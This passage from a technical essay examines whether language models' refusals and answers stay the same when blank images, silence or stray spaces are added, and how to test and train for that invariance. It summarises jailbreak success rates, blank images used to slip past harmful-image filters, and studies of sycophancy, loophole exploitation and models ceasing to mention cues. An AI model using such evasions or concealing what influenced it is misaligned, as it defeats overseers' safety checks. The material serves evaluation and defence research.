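Correctly masked padding can meet the strictest standard, apart from rounding, but a mathematical result rules this out for readable additions. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at the last token. The proof treats the distance between the two states as a function of the model's weights. This function is so smooth that it must be zero either for all weights or only on a vanishingly thin set of them. Some weights separate the two prompts, so the first case is impossible. Random starting weights have zero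 probability of landing in the thin set, and ordinary training doesn't move them into it.

The proof covers text transformers with exact arithmetic, and rounding could in principle make two states equal. But the team compared billions of pairs of prompts in six real models and found no two with the same state. Adding one space to a request makes it a different prompt, so its final state will differ, and the next-token probabilities generally will too. The theorem doesn't establish how large these differences are, so they may be far too small to change a decision.

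### A test for decisions

To test the third strength, an evaluator first lists the empty changes to cover, such as a final line break, a blank image and five seconds of silence. The evaluator also sets a tolerance *τ*, the largest acceptable effect. The model passes if, for every change *t* on the list,

$$F_t-N\le\tau$$

where *F<sub>t</sub>* is the flip rate with that change and *N* is the noise floor. For refusals, the flip rate is the share of requests that switch between refused and answered.

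In a hypothetical test, a developer sends the same 1,000 borderline requests to a voice assistant three times, twice as plain text and once with silent audio attached.

| Did the decision differ from the first plain run? | Requests |
|---|---|
| Only with silence | 35 |
| Only in the second plain run | 15 |
| In both | 15 |
| In neither | 935 |

Across 1,000 requests, the flip rate is 5% (35 + 15) and the noise floor is 3% (15 + 15), so the excess is 2 points. The 95% interval for the excess runs from about 0.6 to 3.4 points, so silence has a real effect, but the developer can't yet tell whether it exceeds a tolerance of 2 points.

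The number of requests needed to detect a two-point excess is about

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.05-0.02^2)}{0.02^2}\approx 970$$

The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the excess. The 0.05 is the share of requests in the first two rows of the table. A noisier model needs a larger test, about 2,340 requests for a noise floor of 10% and a flip rate of 12%.

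Showing that a model passes can take even more requests. If the true excess is 1 point and the noise floor is 3%, the developer needs about 2,500 requests for an 80% chance of showing that the excess is below 2 points. A small test that finds no significant effect therefore doesn't show that the model passes. Testing many changes also raises the chance of a false alarm. With ten independent changes, each tested at the 5% level, a model with no real excess would still fail at least one test 40% of the time, so the evaluator needs a stricter significance level for each test.

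Researchers already use similar measures for other additions to a prompt. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) reports an "invariance rate", the share of questions that get the same answer with and without a user's misleading hint. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) counts switches toward the hinted answer and away from it separately, so that opposite switches don't cancel out. Neither measure subtracts the ordinary variation between runs, so both count some of it as an effect of the hint.

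### Tests that need no correct answer

The idea of comparing outputs for related inputs comes from software engineering. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) used it in *Metamorphic Testing* to test programs whose correct output is hard to know. For example, it is hard to check that a program has found the shortest route through a large road network. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest route from A to B must be as long as the one from B to A, so a program that reports two different lengths has a bug. Another of their tests swaps two equations in a system, which should leave the solution unchanged.

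Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought this method to language models with a testing tool called CheckList. Its invariance tests change the input in a way that should not affect the answer, then count how often the answer changes. In one test, they added random web addresses and user names to tweets about airlines and asked five systems whether each tweet was positive, negative or neutral. The meaningless additions changed between 7.4% and 24.8% of the answers, depending on the system, and in all five they changed more answers than a typing error did.

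CheckList also has tests in which the answer should change in a known direction. For instance, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its rating more positive. An evaluation of empty inputs needs both these tests and invariance tests, because a model that refused every request would pass any invariance test on refusals, and a model that ignored all pictures would be unaffected by blank ones.

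### Why the requirement is worth having

Invariance tests are easy to set up because nobody has to write new correct answers. An evaluator can attach a blank image to any existing set of requests, including real ones that nobody has labelled. The inputs are also realistic, since people leave stray spaces in messages, forget to mute microphones and attach unrelated pictures.

Testing a model without empty inputs can give misleading results about how a deployed system behaves. Because a blank image makes some models refuse more often and others less often, a refusal rate measured with text alone may be too high or too low for a service that accepts pictures. Zhang and colleagues also note that an attacker can add a blank image with no effort, and that it contains nothing for a harmful-image filter to detect. They recommend comparing any image-based attack with a blank image before attributing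 its success to what the image shows.

### When emptiness is informative

The main objection to this requirement is that empty-looking content sometimes matters. In Python, four extra spaces before the line "return total" can make a function stop after the first number instead of adding up the whole list. A blank attachment may mean an upload failed. Silence may mean the user has not spoken yet, in which case the assistant should wait.

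These cases rule out requiring a model to ignore all empty content, but not the narrower requirement. An evaluator can still ask whether a person who noticed the addition would have any reason to decide differently.

| Request | Addition | Reason to change the decision? | Acceptable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typed mathematics question | Five seconds of silence | No | Equally likely to be right |
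| How to build an online persona for a prank | White image | No | An answer, perhaps noting that the image is blank |
| What does this X-ray show? | White image | Yes | A statement that the image is blank |
| What does this Python function return? | Extra indentation in the code | Yes | Possibly a different answer |
| The same question about Python | Two line breaks after the question | No | Equally likely to be right |

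The evaluator should make these judgments before seeing any results, because inventing a reason for a change is easy afterwards. Some additions will remain disputed. For example, a long string of random tokens carries no information about the request, but it resembles some known attacks, so a model can reasonably respond with extra caution. The evaluator should test such strings separately.

Filler tokens make some models more accurate, so a rule that counts every changed answer would penalize a model for getting more answers right. For accuracy, the requirement should therefore count only changes from right to wrong, minus those that occur when the original prompt is simply run again. For refusals, it should limit changes in both directions, because a model with a higher threshold for refusing will refuse fewer harmless requests but usually fewer harmful ones too.

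Exact invariance is impossible, but this is an objection only to the two stricter standards. A tiny shift can change even the model's decision when it is almost evenly split on a request, and the tolerance allows for some of these changes. A single change may do little harm if refusing and answering are both defensible. However, a blank image can push many borderline requests the same way, so that people who attach a picture are consistently treated more strictly or more leniently than people who don't.

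### Cleaning and masking

The simplest remedy is to remove empty content before the model reads it. Software can strip spaces from the end of a request, drop a uniformly white image or cut silence from a recording. Imran and colleagues note that unwanted cues in text are often hard to remove because they may be spread across its wording. Blank images and digital silence are easier to remove because they occupy a known part of the input.

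Cleaning also removes useful information. Deleting a blank image hides a failed upload, and collapsing every run of spaces breaks Python code. The software could replace the image with a note that the attachment was blank, but the added text could itself affect refusals. Cleaning also leaves in place ordinary photographs, which in most models shift the refusal threshold about as much as a blank image does. Software can't safely delete every photograph that looks irrelevant.

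Correct masking is the right remedy for padding that the serving software adds. It removes no useful sensitivity in a language model, because that padding was never meant to carry information. (Image generators that store information in their padding are an exception.)

Masking works less well for content in the middle of an input because it leaves a gap in the token positions. Such gaps sharply lowered accuracy in the lookup task that Liu used. If the software renumbers the later tokens to close the gap, it in effect deletes the content and loses the same information as cleaning does.

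### Training on padded copies

Developers can also add empty content to existing training examples and keep the original answers. Similar training has had mixed results. Rodionov and colleagues found that it restored most of the reasoning length a model lost when irrelevant text was added, but not all of the accuracy. When Wang and colleagues trained Whisper's whole decoder to write nothing during non-speech audio, it stopped transcribing speech as well.

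Such training therefore needs examples in which the same kind of input does matter. Zolkepli's recordings of spoken stock phrases provided such examples for Whisper. Ahmed and colleagues trained models to answer questions when given the right picture and to decline when it was black or wrong, but the models then declined too many answerable questions.

The source of the answers also matters, because a new model trained on an older model's answers may pick up the older model's weaknesses. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compared older answers from GPT-3.5 with fresh ones from the model in training. The goal was to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. The GPT-3.5 answers gave worse results overall in every model tested.

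### Consistency training

Consistency training uses the model's own behavior on a plain request as the target for an altered one. Irpan and colleagues compared two versions. The output version works in three steps:

1. The current model answers the plain request.
2. The developer adds the unwanted cue to the request.
3. Further training teaches the model to give its original answer to the altered request.

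The activation version compares hidden states instead of answers. It minimizes

$$\bigl\|h(\text{altered})-h_0(\text{plain})\bigr\|^2$$

averaged over all layers and over the tokens that both prompts share at the end. Here *h*<sub>0</sub> is the hidden state of the model before training.

The output version was much better at stopping jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get around a model's safety training. On one test, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. It also made the model refuse harmless requests more often. The table averages two tests of each kind.

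| Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless but risky-sounding requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Output version | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Activation version | 38.1% | 88.3% |

The tests used only 191 harmless requests, so the size of the second difference is uncertain. Irpan and colleagues left out the ordinary training examples that teach a model to answer such requests, and expect adding them would help. They also warn that models might learn to ignore too much.

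Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) later tested that warning directly in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with four methods, including both of Irpan's and one from *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) that matches attention patterns. The cue was a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". All four methods made the models follow wrong hints less often, but correct hints lost about as much influence. On the same questions, the drop in following correct hints differed from the drop for wrong ones by only −2 to +7 percentage points, depending on the method.

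This loss matters less for most empty inputs, since silence never indicates the right answer to a mathematics question. But ignoring an empty input is dangerous when its emptiness is informative. For example, a model that has learned to treat every blank image as absent may describe an X-ray it never received. Adding training examples in which the blank image matters could guard against this, but it may make the training less effective. When Gupta and colleagues changed the target answers to account for whether a hint was correct, the models mostly became less resistant to wrong hints without becoming selective about which hints they followed.

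The cue's position during training also matters. After training with hints placed before the question, the activation version removed 82% of Llama's wrong-hint following when the hint came before the answer options, but only 17% when it came after them, even though the hints compared had been about equally influential before training. Training with hints in several positions extended the effect to the end of the prompt, though in Llama it halved the effect at the front. Developers who want a model to ignore blank images should therefore train with images both before and after the request. When the image comes after the request, the activation version could match only the chat template's tokens. This might be enough, because refusal depends heavily on those tokens, but it is untested.

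A model should also remain free to mention what it has noticed. The output version discourages this because its target answers come from prompts without the cue and so never mention it. Imran and colleagues found that models trained this way mentioned the cue less often, even when it had changed their answer. With blank images, the same training could teach a model not to mention a failed upload.

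Their alternative, rate matching, is the closest to invariance of decisions. Suppose a model picks the hinted option 40% of the time with a hint and 5% without it. The method samples many answers to each version and rewards those that bring the 40% closer to 5%. The reward depends only on which option the model picks, so the rest of the answer can vary. On types of hint absent from the training data, rate matching reduced hint-following at least as well as the output version, without a significant drop in how often the models mentioned the hint. It requires a lot of computation, since it drew 128 answers to each version of every training question. In the tests by Gupta and colleagues, it was no better than the other methods at preserving the influence of correct hints.

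All of these methods rely on the text-only decision being good. Qwen3-VL-2B refuses 40% of Zhang's harmless requests when given text alone, so perfect consistency with its text-only decisions would preserve all those refusals. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven forms of consistency training on 108 models deliberately given bad habits. The training generally reduced exploitation of loopholes in a task's scoring, but tended to increase sycophancy. Developers should therefore correct bad text-only decisions first or leave those requests out of training, as Irpan and colleagues did by keeping only harmful requests that the model already refused.

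The training can damage other abilities. Han and colleagues report that the output version lowered one model's score on MATH-500 by 28 points. In their own method, the model answers the altered prompt during training, and a frozen copy that sees the plain prompt scores each token of the answer. This method largely avoided such losses and reduced sycophantic answers from 15.4% to 8.1%, while the output version reduced them to 11.2%.

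None of these studies trained a model to ignore blank images, silence or stray spaces. The methods should work for these inputs too, since they require only pairs of plain and altered requests, but it is unknown whether a model trained this way could still detect a missing picture.

### What an evaluator should run

For a model that accepts images, five conditions cover the main questions.

| Condition | What it measures |
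|---|---|
| Plain request, sent at least twice | Noise floor |
| Request with a blank image | Effect of an empty attachment |
| Request with an unrelated photograph | Whether the effect depends on blankness |
| Request with neutral, readable text as long as the image and in the same place | Effect of added length |
| Question about a picture, with a blank image | Whether the model notices missing evidence |

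The first four conditions should use both harmful and harmless requests, and the evaluator should report the two sets together, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. A rise in refusals of harmful requests doesn't show better safety if refusals of harmless requests rise by the same amount. The harmless requests should be borderline. In Zhang's study, the text-only refusal rate on borderline requests ranged from 3.5% to 87.4% across settings, which left room for it to rise or fall.

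The text in the fourth condition must be visible because masked text creates a positional gap. Liu recommends this kind of control for any claim about the effect of length. For audio models, silence and faint static can replace the images, and a spoken question can test whether the model still responds to speech.

The repeated plain runs should reflect how the service handles requests. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-8B received one prompt by itself, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies, and in a mixed batch of 128. The answer differed only in the batch of eight, starting at the 58th token. An evaluator who compared only the other four runs would have measured no noise.

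Gupta and colleagues found two technical faults that could also distort an invariance test. The option that scored highest as the first token differed from the model's written answer on up to a fifth of prompts, so evaluators should judge the full answer. Merging the newly trained weights into the main model at 16-bit precision changed the results of 48 of 51 trained versions by more than a preset tolerance. A developer who trains a model to ignore empty inputs should therefore repeat the test on the exact version that users will get.
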